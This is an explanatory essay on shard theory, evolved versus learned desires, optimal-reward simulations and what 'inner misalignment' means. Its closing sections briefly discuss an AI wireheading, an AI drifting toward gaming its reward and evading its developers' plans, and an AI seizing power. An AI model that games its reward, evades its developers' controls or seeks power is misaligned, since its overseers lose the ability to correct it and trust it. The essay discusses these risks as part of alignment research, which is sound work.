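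One objection to Turner's view is that training selects agents for getting a lot of reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner replies with the central fact of godshatter, which is that evolution selected for inclusive genetic fitness but didn't produce creatures that want fitness. Selection for reward also selects for anything that reliably goes with it. Suppose an agent gets a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Agents that want reward, agents that want to reach the goal and agents that like red things will all score equally well.

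That answer becomes weaker as training becomes broader. An agent that has to solve mazes and write sonnets won't manage both by liking red things, and reward may be one of the few things its tasks have in common. Turner concedes that a wide range of tasks could strengthen reward-seeking, but he adds that it would equally favor agents that simply do the tasks.

It is also uncertain how far the argument applies to people. Turner restricted it to methods such as REINFORCE, which don't require the agent to search through imagined futures before it acts, but people do search this way, at least for important decisions. He also thinks that most people, unless very hungry, would choose pleasure without pizza over pizza without pleasure. He doubts that pleasure and reward are the same thing in the brain, but his guess still suggests that the experience of eating is a large part of what people want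 from pizza.

### Helping the person in front of you

Juice is an easy case, so Pope and Turner also applied the theory to a trait that people often explain by evolution. The philosopher Peter Singer asked readers to imagine finding a child drowning in a pond. Most people would ruin an expensive pair of shoes to save the child, but few would send the price of the shoes to save a child far away. The usual evolutionary explanation is that our ancestors lived in small groups, where it was useful to help neighbors and be wary of outsiders, and we inherited their bias.

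Pope and Turner think people need to inherit only something much simpler, such as a circuit that produces a reward at the sight of a smile. Someone who helps a lost child find her parents will probably see her smile. Credit assignment then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, including concern for the child's safety. Many such episodes, nearly all of them face to face, build a shard for the welfare of children. The shard is therefore most active when a person can see a child in need, less active when the person only knows about the child, and even less active when the person hears that people are suffering somewhere.

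Shard theory offers a similar explanation for why people won't pay a hundred times as much to save a hundred times as many children. The shard that motivates people to help children formed through encounters with one child at a time, and none of the rewards in those encounters depended on multiplying by the number of children.

Both explanations predict that a preference for helping people nearby will be very common, since almost everyone grows up among people they can see. But if Pope and Turner are right, someone who has spent years getting warm thanks from strangers abroad should feel more drawn to helping distant people than her neighbors do. An inherited bias could also change with experience, so even this finding would not clearly separate the two explanations.

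### What would count against the theory

A theory that could explain any desire by inventing a shard for it would be worthless. Pope and Turner address this worry with a made-up claim that people become timid when surrounded by tall sunflowers. Shard theory could explain this only if past rewards had strengthened timid behavior near sunflowers, and ordinary lives don't contain such rewards. If the claim were true, it would be evidence against the theory.

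Turner makes the same point about experiments in which people obeyed cruel orders. The orders came from an authoritative man in a lab coat, and people have often been rewarded for deferring to such men. He would be surprised if people became just as obedient around a chihuahua. But nobody expects sunflowers or chihuahuas to have these effects, so the examples don't favor shard theory over common sense.

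An experiment with pigeons, published in 2012, is more informative. Like people, pigeons can be reluctant to give up on something they have started, a bias known as the *sunk cost fallacy*. Pope and Turner suspect that many biases are by-products of learning. If this bias is one of them, it should depend on a pigeon's past experience.

In the experiment, pecking a green key 30 times brought food, and so did pecking a red key 10 times. Four pigeons all preferred red when they hadn't started on either key. But after 10 pecks on green, they chose to go back to it 76.5% of the time, even though green still required 20 pecks and red only 10. After 15 pecks on green, they went back 87.8% of the time. For another four pigeons, the number of pecks remaining on green was random, so they couldn't predict it from the pecks they had already made. These birds strongly preferred red however many pecks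 they had already made.

The habit of returning to green depended on training, whereas an inborn rule to finish whatever one has started should have affected both groups. If both had kept returning to green, the result would have been hard for Pope and Turner to explain. The habit also delayed the food, so the first group had not simply learned the fastest route to a reward. But four birds is a tiny group, and the 76.5% figure was not statistically significant. Almost any theory of learning also predicts that differently trained birds will behave differently. The evidence for shard theory would be stronger if researchers used it to predict in advance which kind of training produces the habit.

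Udell thinks one problem might prove the theory false. As people get older, they become better at recognizing their past mistakes, sometimes long afterward and without any new reward or punishment. Inborn reward circuits can't have become more sophisticated in the meantime. He suggests that shards may learn to influence which experiences the brain revisits, and so strengthen themselves or weaken competing shards, but he admits that this doesn't explain much yet.

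### What Pope and Turner left out

Pope and Turner limited their essay to simple cases, setting aside imitation, culture, moral reflection and *learned reinforcers*, which are rewarding only because of what a person has learned. These are large omissions for a theory of human values. Some critics think that people acquire most of their values through language and their social groups, with inborn drives only as a foundation. *Shard Theory: is it true for humans?* compares the theory's emphasis on context to conditioning, in which an animal learns to associate a situation with a reward. It objects that the theory ignores top-down influences, which may make value learning less local.

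Filan is an example of such an influence. He is a vegan for moral reasons and has nothing against the taste of meat. Pope, who had just said that abstract reflection rarely affects what people choose to eat, replied that Filan was unusual. He tentatively suggested that people learn to prefer symmetry in their beliefs, which can lead them to extend their moral concern to animals. Udell thinks that in moral reflection generally, shards may search for a common rule that satisfies each of them in its own contexts, much as philosophers test a moral theory against their intuitions about particular cases.

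Pope thinks that parts of the brain act as learned reinforcers, which learn to assess a person's thoughts and to reward or discourage them. A shard might become active when a person's thinking turns rude and push it toward politeness, without any reward that an observer could see. This would let the theory cover many more human values, but it would also make the theory harder to test, because someone could invoke private, learned rewards to explain almost any desire.

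### The charge of vagueness

Filan asked Pope whether the same shard can both suggest ideas and choose among them, or whether different shards do these two jobs. Pope declined to answer because he had no evidence favoring either picture. Filan later asked what the theory says about human values. Pope said that they are more like negotiated coalitions than a single final objective, and that the main lesson he draws is that a simple learning process can produce very complicated values.

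In December 2022, a broadly sympathetic critic complained that shard theory had no precise definition of a shard, no procedure for finding one in a given agent, and no account of how shards' bids combine into an action. The critic asked for a formal model, even a toy one. Another reader thought that most of the theory's true claims were already in the literature on predictive processing and on minds with many parts, and that the new vocabulary made this harder to notice.

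Turner's main reply is that the theory does rule things out, since a shard should be active only in contexts like those in which past rewards strengthened it. One critic suggested that shard theory only restates a common assumption among machine learning researchers, that neural networks are "just a set of heuristics". Turner answered that he takes this to mean a collection of shallow statistical functions, whereas shard theory is about how simple heuristics interlock to form intelligence. He has said that he burned out before getting past the introductory material and turned to experiments to test whether real networks develop several shards for different situations.

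Pope's refusal to guess is reasonable in a young theory, but it doesn't answer the critics. REINFORCE has an exact rule for how much each reward changes each weight, but Pope and Turner have no such rule for the brain. They can suggest which rewards might have produced an existing desire, but they can seldom predict from a child's rewards which desires she will have.

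## Evolved rewards that train learned desires

Selection and learning can both explain the same desire, because selection can shape the rewards, and the rewards can shape what each person comes to want. Neither side rejects this outline. In Yudkowsky's example, a bird learns to fly from lurches in the air, and Pope and Turner begin with inborn reward circuitry. They leave open how much is inborn, a question Steven Byrnes has tried to answer.

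### A teacher and a learner in one brain

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The *learning subsystem*, which includes the cortex, acquires all of its knowledge of the world from experience. The *steering subsystem*, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, is inborn and supplies the signals that the learning subsystem learns from. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* says that evolution "built a teacher inside the same brain" as the learner. The steering subsystem also runs the reflexes that an animal needs at birth, before it has had time to learn.

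The steering subsystem's signals play the same role as reward functions in AI training, but Asterisk describes them as much more diverse, elaborate, and specific to each species. They don't simply reward survival or reproduction, which, like the eggs in Yudkowsky's bird example, come too late for the animal to learn from.

Saliva is a simple example of how the two parts work together. A circuit in the steering subsystem detects food in the mouth. If the mouth is still dry at that point, saliva should have started earlier, so the circuit sends a correction to a part of the learning subsystem that predicts when saliva will be useful. After enough corrections, this predictor responds to whatever usually comes before eating, such as reading the description of a dish on a menu. The genome only has to specify the circuit that detects food and its connection to something that can learn, not a circuit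 for menus. Byrnes calls such a predictor a *thought assessor*, because it responds to what a person is thinking as well as to what she senses.

People also have to predict how rewarding something will be. A diner can't taste every dish before ordering, so she relies on an estimate learned from earlier meals. *Reward Function Design* makes this point about artificial learners with a similar structure, which generally judge complex plans by a learned estimate of reward rather than the reward itself. Training pulls the estimate toward the true reward, but the two can differ in unfamiliar situations.

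Both the reward and the learned estimate of it can therefore be wrong. Sucralose tastes good without supplying calories, so the reward no longer indicates a benefit to fitness. When a diner orders something new and hates it, she has overestimated the reward. Selection is responsible for the first error and learning for the second, though both can look like a person wanting the wrong thing.

### What is inborn about disgust

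LawrenceC wrote in a summary of shard theory that, under the theory, genes can supply only the rewards, the learning algorithms and a few reactions to stimuli, while Byrnes's steering subsystem contains social instincts and complex drives such as disgust and awe. Byrnes replied that this contrast was confused, because he more or less agrees that genes can supply only those things. The contrast seems sharper than it is because people use the word "disgust" for several things.

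He separates three of them:

| What "disgust" can mean | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| The reaction: somewhat involuntary muscle movements and the feelings that go with them | Inborn |
| The concept: a person's idea of what disgust is | Learned, as part of her world model |
| The triggers: the situations and thoughts that set off the reaction | Mostly learned, by a thought assessor |

Byrnes recalls hearing that there are two inborn disgust reactions, with different facial expressions. English speakers use one word for both, and other cultures may divide them differently, so the concept of disgust can't simply be a copy of an inborn reaction.

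His example of a learned trigger is the thought of licking one's own armpit. Many people feel a little disgust on reading this, even though they have tasted nothing disgusting and genes could not have specified a response to that particular sentence. A thought assessor has learned to send a signal to a brainstem circuit, which produces the reaction. The same circuit receives tastes and smells directly, so some things can disgust a person without any learning.

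The desire for juice likewise involves an inborn response to sugar, a learned concept of juice, and a learned tendency to want some when a pouch comes into view. Pope and Turner would call only this tendency a juice shard. Asking whether the desire for juice is innate lumps all three together, and asking whether disgust is innate makes the same mistake.

Shard theory is compatible with Byrnes's picture of drives. One reader called shard theory mostly a catchier name for that picture, with some claims about AI added. That is unfair to Pope and Turner, whose account of how a reflex grows into a shard that bids for plans is a theory of the learning subsystem.

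### Rewards for social life

Byrnes gives innate drives a larger role in social behavior than Pope and Turner do. He argues in *Re SMTM* that working out exactly what these drives are should be the top priority of neuroscience and psychology, while Pope and Turner didn't try to list them.

Some inborn social reactions may be simple. Suppose Zoe says "hey" to a friend who doesn't notice. She says it again, louder and closer to his ear, then waves her hand, then pokes him. Humans inherited a tendency to turn toward sudden noises and movements, perhaps because it helped their ancestors notice predators and prey, and Zoe has learned from experience how to trigger it in other people. On Byrnes's view, the friend's brain therefore doesn't need to know that her actions mean someone wants his attention.

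In late 2025, Byrnes described two inborn social rewards that he thinks shape much of human life. In his account, *sympathy reward* makes it pleasant to believe that a friend is happy and unpleasant to believe that she is suffering. *Approval reward* makes it pleasant to believe that people one likes or admires think well of one. Both respond to beliefs about another person's feelings, so that person doesn't have to be present.

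This changes the explanation of helping. Pope and Turner treat concern for an absent child as left over from encounters with children who were present and smiled. Byrnes proposes that thinking the absent child is now safe can itself be rewarding, so the concern can keep growing without the helper seeing a smile. However, he infers these rewards from the behavior they would explain. Pope and Turner's account has the advantage that a simple visual circuit could plausibly detect a smile.

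The brain has no sensor for a friend's happiness as it has taste buds for food. The steering subsystem would have to get this information from the learning subsystem, which represents people differently in every brain and keeps changing. One reader noted that whatever responds to "my kid" has to keep learning as both the child and the parent's ways of thinking change. Another was puzzled about how genes could determine whether someone else's sadness makes a person sad or spitefully pleased. Byrnes proposes that the sign of the reward depends on whether the brain is treating the other person as a friend or an enemy, but this leaves much unexplained about how genes and learning together produce the response.

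Status is harder to assign to either part. In a reply to LawrenceC about disgust, Byrnes also considered the tendency to listen to authority. He thought a child could learn "Don't mess with Elodie or she'll beat me up" by ordinary reinforcement, without special help from her genes. He suspected that some simple inborn reactions also contribute to status hierarchies, but he didn't know which ones. Approval reward is a plausible candidate. If admiration is rewarding, a child will learn to do whatever people around her admire, such as hunting in one society or passing exams in another. The desire for status would then have an evolved origin, but almost all of its details would belong to a learned shard.

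### Choosing a reward by its results

If selection shapes rewards, it should be possible to calculate what a good reward looks like. The computer scientists Satinder Singh and Andrew Barto and the psychologist Richard Lewis set up this problem formally. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, define the optimal reward as

*r*\* = argmax over *r* in *R* of E[*F*(*h*)]

The symbols have the following meanings:

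- *R* is the set of all reward functions that a particular learner could have. Each one, *r*, assigns a number to every state the learner can be in.
- *h* is a history, the complete record of one learner's life in one world as it learns from *r*.
- *F* is the fitness function, which gives each history a score.
- E is the average over the worlds into which the learner might be born.
- "argmax" picks out the *r* for which that average is highest, and *r*\* is the name for it.

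Finding *r*\* takes two loops. The inner loop is one lifetime. A learner starts out ignorant in a randomly chosen world, acts, receives rewards from *r*, and adjusts its behavior. At the end, *F* scores its life. The outer loop repeats this in many worlds for each reward function and averages that function's scores. The learner never receives its fitness score, which is used only to select the reward function.

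The best reward for producing fitness may not be fitness itself. Fitness would be a reasonable choice for a learner with unlimited time, since a good enough learning method will eventually find the best behavior for whatever reward it gets. But real learners die, explore only a little of their world, and often act long before they can see the results. Rewarding useful steps along the way can make up for these limits. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, frames the problem as designing rewards for "bounded agents", meaning agents with such limits. The best reward depends on the learner as well as the goal, so two species under the same selection pressures could need different rewards if one learned faster.

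### A taste for water when only food counts

Singh and colleagues tested this in a simulated six-by-six grid, divided by barriers into four rooms. One corner has food and another has water. Their locations differ from world to world but stay the same throughout the agent's lifetime of 75,000 steps. The agent can move, eat and drink. Eating makes it not hungry for one step, and its fitness goes up by one for each step that it isn't hungry.

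Water adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat. After a drink, the agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step, so it has to keep going back and forth between the two corners. Even if it takes a direct route, it may become thirsty before it reaches the food. If the food is five moves from the water and every move succeeds, the agent has about a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of arriving still able to eat. If the food is ten moves away, the chance falls to about 35%.

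The agents learned by *Q-learning*, a method that keeps a running estimate of how much reward will follow each action in each situation. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action just taken toward the reward received plus the highest estimate for any action in the next situation. Suppose only eating brings a reward. The first time the agent drinks, it receives no reward and enters a situation where it hasn't yet learned to expect any, so it learns nothing about drinking. It has to find the food while not thirsty, then learn that the square before the food leads to reward, and so on, one square at a time, back to the water.

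Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each giving a number between −1 and 1 to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The best one was as follows:

| State | Reward |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 0.5 |

The important difference is between the first two rows, where a hungry agent is penalized slightly less if it isn't thirsty. Drinking therefore improves its reward immediately, whether or not it has found the food. Many reward functions led to more eating than the best one that didn't depend on thirst, and all of them penalized thirst in this way.

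The size of the penalty also mattered. Results were best at 0.04 per step and worsened quickly above or below that. A drink lasts ten steps on average, so at 0.04 per step it saves the agent about 0.4, less than the agent gets for a meal. At 0.4 per step, a drink would save about 4, and the agent would have little reason to leave the water. Some of the reward functions did produce agents that were hardly ever thirsty but didn't eat enough.

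The simplest reward, which was positive for eating and zero for everything else, did very badly. Singh and colleagues suspect this is because it had no negative values. A small negative reward for each step spent hungry makes the actions an agent has already tried look worse than the ones it hasn't, so it explores. This helps even when nothing in the environment can harm the agent.

This is a small-scale example of godshatter. The fitness function counts only food, but the winning reward also includes something like a desire for water. An agent with this reward would keep drinking in a world where thirst no longer interfered with eating, just as people keep eating sugar now that calories are plentiful. The location of the water differed from world to world, so no reward function could encode it, and each agent had to learn its own route.

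### Opening boxes before there is food in them

The other experiment produced behavior closer to curiosity. The grid had two boxes in randomly chosen corners. When an agent opened a closed box, it stayed half open for one step. The agent could eat the food inside during that step, but then the food escaped. An open box had a 10% chance of closing again at each step. In one version, an agent lived for 20,000 steps but the boxes contained food only during the second half, so nothing it did in the first half could add to its fitness.

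Out of about 54,000 reward functions, the best for this world gave −0.05 for most states in which the agent was hungry, but only −0.01 when a box was half open. The agents therefore spent the first half of their lives learning to open empty boxes. When food appeared at step 10,000, they immediately began eating at nearly their full rate. Agents with the best reward based on eating alone had to start learning about boxes at that point.

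Someone watching the first half of such a life might say that the agent liked to play. Yudkowsky had suggested that a drive like curiosity stands in for a piece of knowledge, in this case that opening boxes will be useful later. The agent doesn't know this and has only a slight preference for half-open boxes. The outer loop selected that preference because agents with it ate more.

The example also suggests a limit on how much learned shards can explain. To explain why a child likes to explore, a shard theorist might look for earlier occasions when exploring led to food or a smile. Singh and colleagues cite extensive psychological evidence that people and animals don't explore and play merely because these activities once helped satisfy a biological need. They treat the reward for exploring as inborn, like the reward for food. Shard theory is compatible with this, but only if curiosity is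 counted as another inborn reward.

In both experiments, Singh and colleagues chose what the rewards could depend on, so the thirst reward was possible only because the agents could already sense thirst. Their outer loop also tried every reward function on the list and kept the best. Natural selection can't do this because it works by small changes, and it may get stuck with a reward that is better than similar ones but not the best. The optimal reward is therefore an ideal to compare an animal's rewards with, not a prediction of what they will be. But the experiments show that a process that scores only fitness can favor rewards for other things, even when fitness itself is available as a reward.

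### Inheriting goals and habits together

Singh and colleagues let their agents inherit rewards but no behavior. Real animals inherit both, and a 1991 simulation by David Ackley and Michael Littman shows that inheriting both makes a difference. Mitchell and Forrest describe the simulation in their 1993 review of the field, *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*.

Ackley and Littman's creatures lived on a grid with food, predators and hiding places. Each had two small neural networks. The *evaluation network* took the creature's situation as input and produced a number for how good it was. Its connections never changed during the creature's life, so it worked as a set of inborn goals, such as "being near food is good". The *action network* controlled where the creature moved, and it changed with experience. Learning strengthened the tendency to take steps that raised the evaluation network's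 score and weakened the tendency to take steps that lowered it.

The genes specified all the connections of the evaluation network and the starting connections of the action network. A creature that had collected enough energy could reproduce, passing on its genes, with occasional mutations, but nothing it had learned. Creatures that starved or met a predator left no more offspring. Ackley and Littman didn't write a fitness function, though Singh and colleagues did in their later work.

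They compared how long three kinds of population lasted before dying out. On average, populations with both learning and evolution lasted longest. Those with learning alone lasted almost as long, and those with evolution alone died out much sooner.

The inherited goals had a less predictable history. In early generations, the genes for valuing food were much the same in every creature, while the genes for approaching it varied. Creatures had to learn to approach food, and one that didn't value food would have learned the wrong thing. Later, the genes for approaching food became nearly uniform, and the genes for valuing it began to vary. Once creatures approached food from birth, the goal that used to teach this behavior mattered less, so selection no longer removed mutations that damaged it.

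### How learning can make itself unnecessary

This replacement of learned behavior by inborn behavior is a form of the *Baldwin effect*, named after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin. Ordinary selection is enough to produce it, though it can look as if offspring inherit what their parents learned. Mitchell and Forrest explain it with a simple model by Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan.

Each individual in the model has 20 connections, and its genes set each one to on, off, or undecided. Only one of the 1,048,576 possible on/off combinations is useful. Without learning, selection can't favor partial progress, because an individual with 19 correct connections does no better than one with none. With learning, an individual gets 1,000 attempts at guessing its undecided connections. An individual with ten undecided connections and the rest correct has about a 62% chance of finding the solution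 in its lifetime. One with only five undecided will almost certainly find it, and much sooner. Individuals that succeed sooner have higher fitness, so selection gradually replaces guesses with correct inborn settings. Evolution found individuals with every connection correct only when they could learn.

The effect depends on learning being useful but costly. If individuals could learn the solution instantly, those born with it would have hardly any advantage. This may be why humans have an inborn liking for sweetness but no inborn knowledge of apples. (Apples also differ from place to place, and the Baldwin effect requires a problem that stays the same for many generations.)

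Ackley and Littman also reported an effect they called *shielding*. Good inborn behavior can protect bad goals from selection, since a creature that already does the right thing may survive despite its goals. For godshatter, this is another way a goal can stop promoting fitness. The usual example is a changed environment, as when candy becomes cheap, but in the simulation goals could decay even while the creatures were doing well, because their behavior no longer depended on those goals. Mitchell and Forrest caution that Ackley and Littman hadn't fully analyzed the change in the food genes or measured how strong it was.

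### Rebuilding the old simulation

Ackley and Littman did not report many of the details needed to repeat their work, or any statistical tests. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the world on a 100-by-100 grid and ran 4,000 trials for each kind of population. They stopped a trial when every creature had died, or after 2,000 steps.

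| Population | Average survival (steps) | Trials that reached step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075.5 | 479 |
| Learning only | 1,014.6 | 347 |
| Neither, with fixed networks | 905.4 | 133 |
| Random movement | 863.8 | 132 |
| Evolution only | 836.9 | 92 |

The three original conditions rank in the same order as in 1991. Learning accounted for most of the improvement, and evolution added only 61 steps. Evolution without learning did worse than random movement, probably because 2,000 steps allow few generations, so offspring mostly inherit behavior that selection has barely tested.

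Learning helped even in populations without evolution, which is odd because nothing had shaped the goals the creatures learned from. One possible explanation is that each trial lasted until its last creature died, so a few creatures that happened to start with useful goals could prolong it.

Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo also replaced the neural networks with short lists of adjustable rules. With learning alone, these populations survived for 1,149.1 steps on average, longer than the neural ones did with both learning and evolution. The learner's design mattered more than whether evolution was added, so comparisons of learning and evolution in such simulations may reflect the particular learner more than the two processes in general.

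The trials of the rebuilt version were too short to confirm what happened to the inherited goals. Those effects appeared in runs of more than three million steps, over a thousand times longer than the new trials.

### Evolving a better beginner

Ackley and Littman's creatures also inherited the starting state of the network that learns, which newer work has studied. In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (eLife, August 2026), Midler and Vazquez trained each network in a population for a short period and then selected the ones that performed best. Because selection came after training, it could favor networks that learned well. The offspring received slightly mutated copies of their parents' connections from before training, so they inherited nothing their parents had learned.

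One task was to learn facts about various items, for example that a canary can grow, move, fly and sing. After 4,000 generations of evolution, the networks still did poorly on it before training, but they needed only 148 rounds of training to master it, compared with 1,597 for networks that started from random connections.

eLife's editors rated the evidence as incomplete. The networks faced the same task in every generation, whereas an animal's brain has to prepare it for many different ones. One reviewer wanted a comparison with networks that went through repeated training and mutation without selection, to find out how much selection was contributing. The other pointed out that earlier researchers had already developed very similar methods.

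Midler and Vazquez don't vary the rewards, so their result is no evidence about evolved desires. It is relevant to shard theory because the theory assumes that the cortex starts out locally random. If genes can instead give a learner a head start, two children with the same rewards and experiences might form different shards. The simulation probably exaggerates the possible size of this head start, since its networks inherit every connection exactly, except for mutations. As Midler and Vazquez acknowledge, genes don't encode the strengths of individual synapses, though they can encode the coarse wiring between regions.

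*Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2025) describes another simulation, in which creatures inherit reward values from their mothers, along with expectations of how much reward each kind of event will bring. Each creature revises its reward values based on experience, and its offspring inherit the revised values. Populations of these creatures gave up a harmful behavior that their rewards had originally favored, and they came to respond appropriately to new objects.

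That is a much faster way to repair a bad reward than waiting for a mutation to spread, but as far as anyone knows, brains don't work like this. A mother who has learned to dislike candy doesn't pass on an altered response to sugar.

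## Mistakes made when the two meanings are merged

An evolved desire and a learned shard have little in common beyond the word:

| | Evolved desire | Learned shard |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Genes in a population | Connections in one brain or network |
| Process | Natural selection | Reinforcement, through credit assignment |
| Time | Hundreds of generations or more | Minutes to years |
| What it is a fragment of | Fitness, selection's one criterion | One person's or network's whole set of values |
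| Does it differ with upbringing? | Little, though its expression may | Yes, often a great deal |
| What would remove it | Many generations of selection against it | New learning that weakens it |

Most confusions come from taking an entry in one column and applying it to the other.

### Taking learned shards for instincts

Someone who has read Yudkowsky's essay may mistake a "juice shard" for an instinct, and shard theory for the claim that people are born with many instincts. Pope and Turner argue nearly the opposite. They grant that human values look like the product of "hack after evolutionary hack", but deny that they are. Udell's *Shard Theory: An Overview* defines the subject as the relationship between a learner's rewards and the values it learns.

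Pope and Turner don't deny that evolution helped shape human desires. In reply to a reader, Turner confirmed that it supplied some nudges, such as toward friendship and away from disgusting things. People develop shards from these inborn nudges through learning.

Romantic jealousy is hard for shard theory to explain because shards are learned. When a reader asked how simple reward circuitry could produce jealousy, Turner answered that he didn't know. He guessed that people get the idea from their culture, and that bad experiences of ending up alone then strengthen it. Someone who mistakes shards for instincts would expect jealousy to be one of the theory's easiest cases, since ancestors who guarded their partners would have lost fewer of them to rivals.

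The mistake can also make evidence against shard theory look like evidence for it. Another reader pointed out that a new mother's brain changes during pregnancy, so that she immediately grooms and looks after her young, even though she has never done so before. That is a problem for a theory that relies on past rewards, but someone who thinks shards are instincts would count it in the theory's favor.

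### Calling reward circuits "shards"

In 2022, a commenter on Pope and Turner's essay quoted Tooby and Cosmides on adaptation-executers and asked whether reward circuitry could itself be viewed as "evolutionary shards" created in the pursuit of reproductive fitness. The commenter called the idea highly speculative, but it is sound as an account of evolutionary history, because it applies the idea of godshatter to the reward circuitry. The essay itself uses a similar phrase, describing humans as "value shard-executors" instead of reward-maximizers.

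Shard theory has to distinguish a reward circuit from the shards it strengthens. Pope and Turner define a shard by the past rewards that built it, but no reward in a child's life built her sugar circuit. The circuit they imagine has two inputs, the state of her taste buds and how much she needs food. It responds the same way to juice and honey and, unlike a shard, it doesn't bid for plans.

The same circuit can also produce different shards. Turner says he would have learned to like lollipops if he had tasted only lollipops while his values were forming, and chocolate if he had tasted only chocolate. If only electrical stimulation of his taste buds had set off the circuit, he would have learned to like that. Conversely, *Shard Theory: is it true for humans?* points out that a dog given a person's experiences would probably end up with different values from the person's. The post presents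 this as a difficulty for shard theory, but Pope and Turner can answer that dogs have different reward circuits. They couldn't answer so simply if "shard" meant both the circuit and the value.

The commenter's next example depends on the same distinction. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander had described a theory that grief is a repeated prediction error, as when a widow wakes up expecting her husband to be there and he isn't. The commenter suggested that many of her shards involve her husband, and that each has to adjust before the grief can end. Learned shards could adjust over some months, but an evolved desire for companionship couldn't, so she will still have it when the grief is over.

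### Misaligned with what?

*Inner misalignment* is a mismatch between what a process selected or rewarded and what the resulting agent pursues. Evolution and learning both shape every human, so the claim that humans are misaligned could refer to fitness or to reward. In ordinary speech, it could also mean that people act against their own values.

One of Pope's early comments was ambiguous in this way. He wrote that only a failure of inner alignment had ever produced human values. A reader, thinking of evolution, replied that a gun that has fired one bullet can probably fire a second, but there is no reason to expect the second to hit the first. Turner agreed that most of evolution's bullets would miss human values. He said the more interesting mismatch was between a person's reward system and her values, which Pope's comment had not made clear.

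Three familiar choices come out differently by each standard:

| Choice | Compared with fitness | Compared with reward | Compared with the person's own values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using contraception | Usually a mismatch | Match | Match, if she doesn't want a child now |
| Drinking something with a calorie-free sweetener | Mismatch when food is scarce, unclear otherwise | Match | Depends on her reasons |
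| Refusing direct stimulation of one's reward circuits | Match | Mismatch | Match |

Yudkowsky writes in *Thou Art Godshatter* that human brains "don't perform a check for reproductive efficacy" before they supply sexual pleasure, so a couple using birth control gets the pleasure without having a child. This reduces their fitness if they end up with fewer descendants. Using birth control to space out their children and raise them better may not reduce it.

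The sweetener is a less clear example than it seems. During a famine, a taste for sucralose would be a handicap. In a country with too much food, the missing calories may be good for the drinker, though nobody knows how they affect her number of descendants. If she chose the drink because she enjoys sweet things and wants to stay healthy, it serves both values. But she may have been trying to lose her sweet tooth. Pope and Turner note that valuing donuts doesn't mean wanting to go on valuing them, just as many people with a fear of spiders would be glad to lose it.

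Refusing direct stimulation of the brain's reward system is the reverse of contraception. *Shard Theory: is it true for humans?* describes how the psychologist Milner discovered this system by putting an electrode in the wrong part of a rat's brain. Rats that could switch on such an electrode with a lever pressed it to exhaustion, ignoring food and water even when close to death. Rats in that state won't reproduce, so refusing the stimulation is good for fitness. But refusing is a mismatch with reward, since hardly anything else could trigger the reward circuits as strongly. Listing contraception and this refusal together as signs that "humans are misaligned" therefore combines two different mismatches, the first with fitness and the second with reward.

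The rats had already felt the stimulation, while people who refuse it usually haven't. One participant in a discussion with Pope conceded that anyone who pressed a button for such stimulation once would want to press it again. This is consistent with Pope's claim that people in a new environment often get less reward than they could because they keep acting on values they learned in the old one.

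Even "misaligned with fitness" can mean more than one thing. In the debate *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, one side argues that in many species only a tiny fraction of individuals reproduce, so an individual's failure to spread its genes is the normal outcome. The other side says that humans fail to spread their genes "given the opportunities available to them". This qualification matters because a stag that loses every fight had no opportunity to reproduce, while a healthy man who has never considered donating sperm has an opportunity he doesn't use.

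It is also debatable whether a person can be misaligned with reward. The reader who wrote about the bullets argued that selection kept whichever reward signals increased fitness, given how brains really respond to them. This didn't require any brain to maximize its reward, so a person who doesn't maximize it hasn't failed at anything. Turner answered that his argument requires only some standard by which the brain reinforces one behavior over another. That is enough to show that values and reward can differ. But the reader was right that "misalignment" is an odd name for the difference, because it suggests that someone or something wanted reward to be maximized.

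### Why one mismatch is welcome and the other a warning

Turner and Pope often welcome a mismatch between values and reward because they see reward as a tool for shaping an agent. Turner doesn't want an AI that mainly values its own reward, since such an AI wouldn't value people. Pope adds that if learned goals always pointed toward maximum reward, a sufficiently powerful AI would probably wirehead as soon as it could. People mostly care about things in the world rather than reward, and some care about all of humanity. So Pope asks how to create a mismatch that leads to values compatible with ours.

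He is hopeful because he thinks rewards and values are related in a predictable way. If someone had slightly stronger rewards for playing with dogs, he would expect her to like dogs a bit more, not to want to cover the universe in microscopic dog faces.

Yudkowsky and Soares use the mismatch between human desires and fitness as a warning because they put AI developers in the position of natural selection. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky is glad that humans have their many desires, but he also calls humans "as alien to evolution as our Maker is alien to us". The result suits humans but not the process that made them, and by the same comparison an AI's desires would suit the AI but not its developers. On Clearer Thinking, Soares added that the gap between what our ancestors pursued and what was good for them was small until people invented things like Oreos and Doritos. He expects new technology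 to widen the gap for AI as well.

The two attitudes are compatible. The trainer who rewards a dog for raising its paws doesn't need it to value raising them, as long as it learns to stand. Likewise, developers can be content with an AI that doesn't care about reward, provided it cares about what they were using reward to teach. But an AI could come to care about many things other than reward, and most of them aren't what its developers meant to teach. Pope and Turner's best evidence that the intended values can still develop is that people in very different families and cultures regularly grow up caring about each other. One critic replied that sociopaths grow up in the same societies and turn out differently, which suggests that a lot depends on the inborn rewards, and nobody knows exactly what those are.

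A welcome mismatch between an AI's desires and its reward may also be hard to maintain. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes argues that continued learning improves an agent's estimate of what will bring reward, and that its desires follow this estimate. An AI that initially cared about its task would then be drawn steadily toward gaming the reward. Developers could try to stop this process at the right moment, but he warns that the learning algorithm may circumvent their plan.

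*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* considers how dangerous a mismatch would be by comparing strange motives in AI to the strange way image classifiers see. Small changes to a picture that wouldn't fool a person can fool a classifier, yet classifiers can be reliable enough to use, and AIs with alien motives might be too. Still, the essay calls it extremely dangerous to depend on such motives to keep an AI smarter than humans from taking power.

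### Putting the complexity in the wrong place

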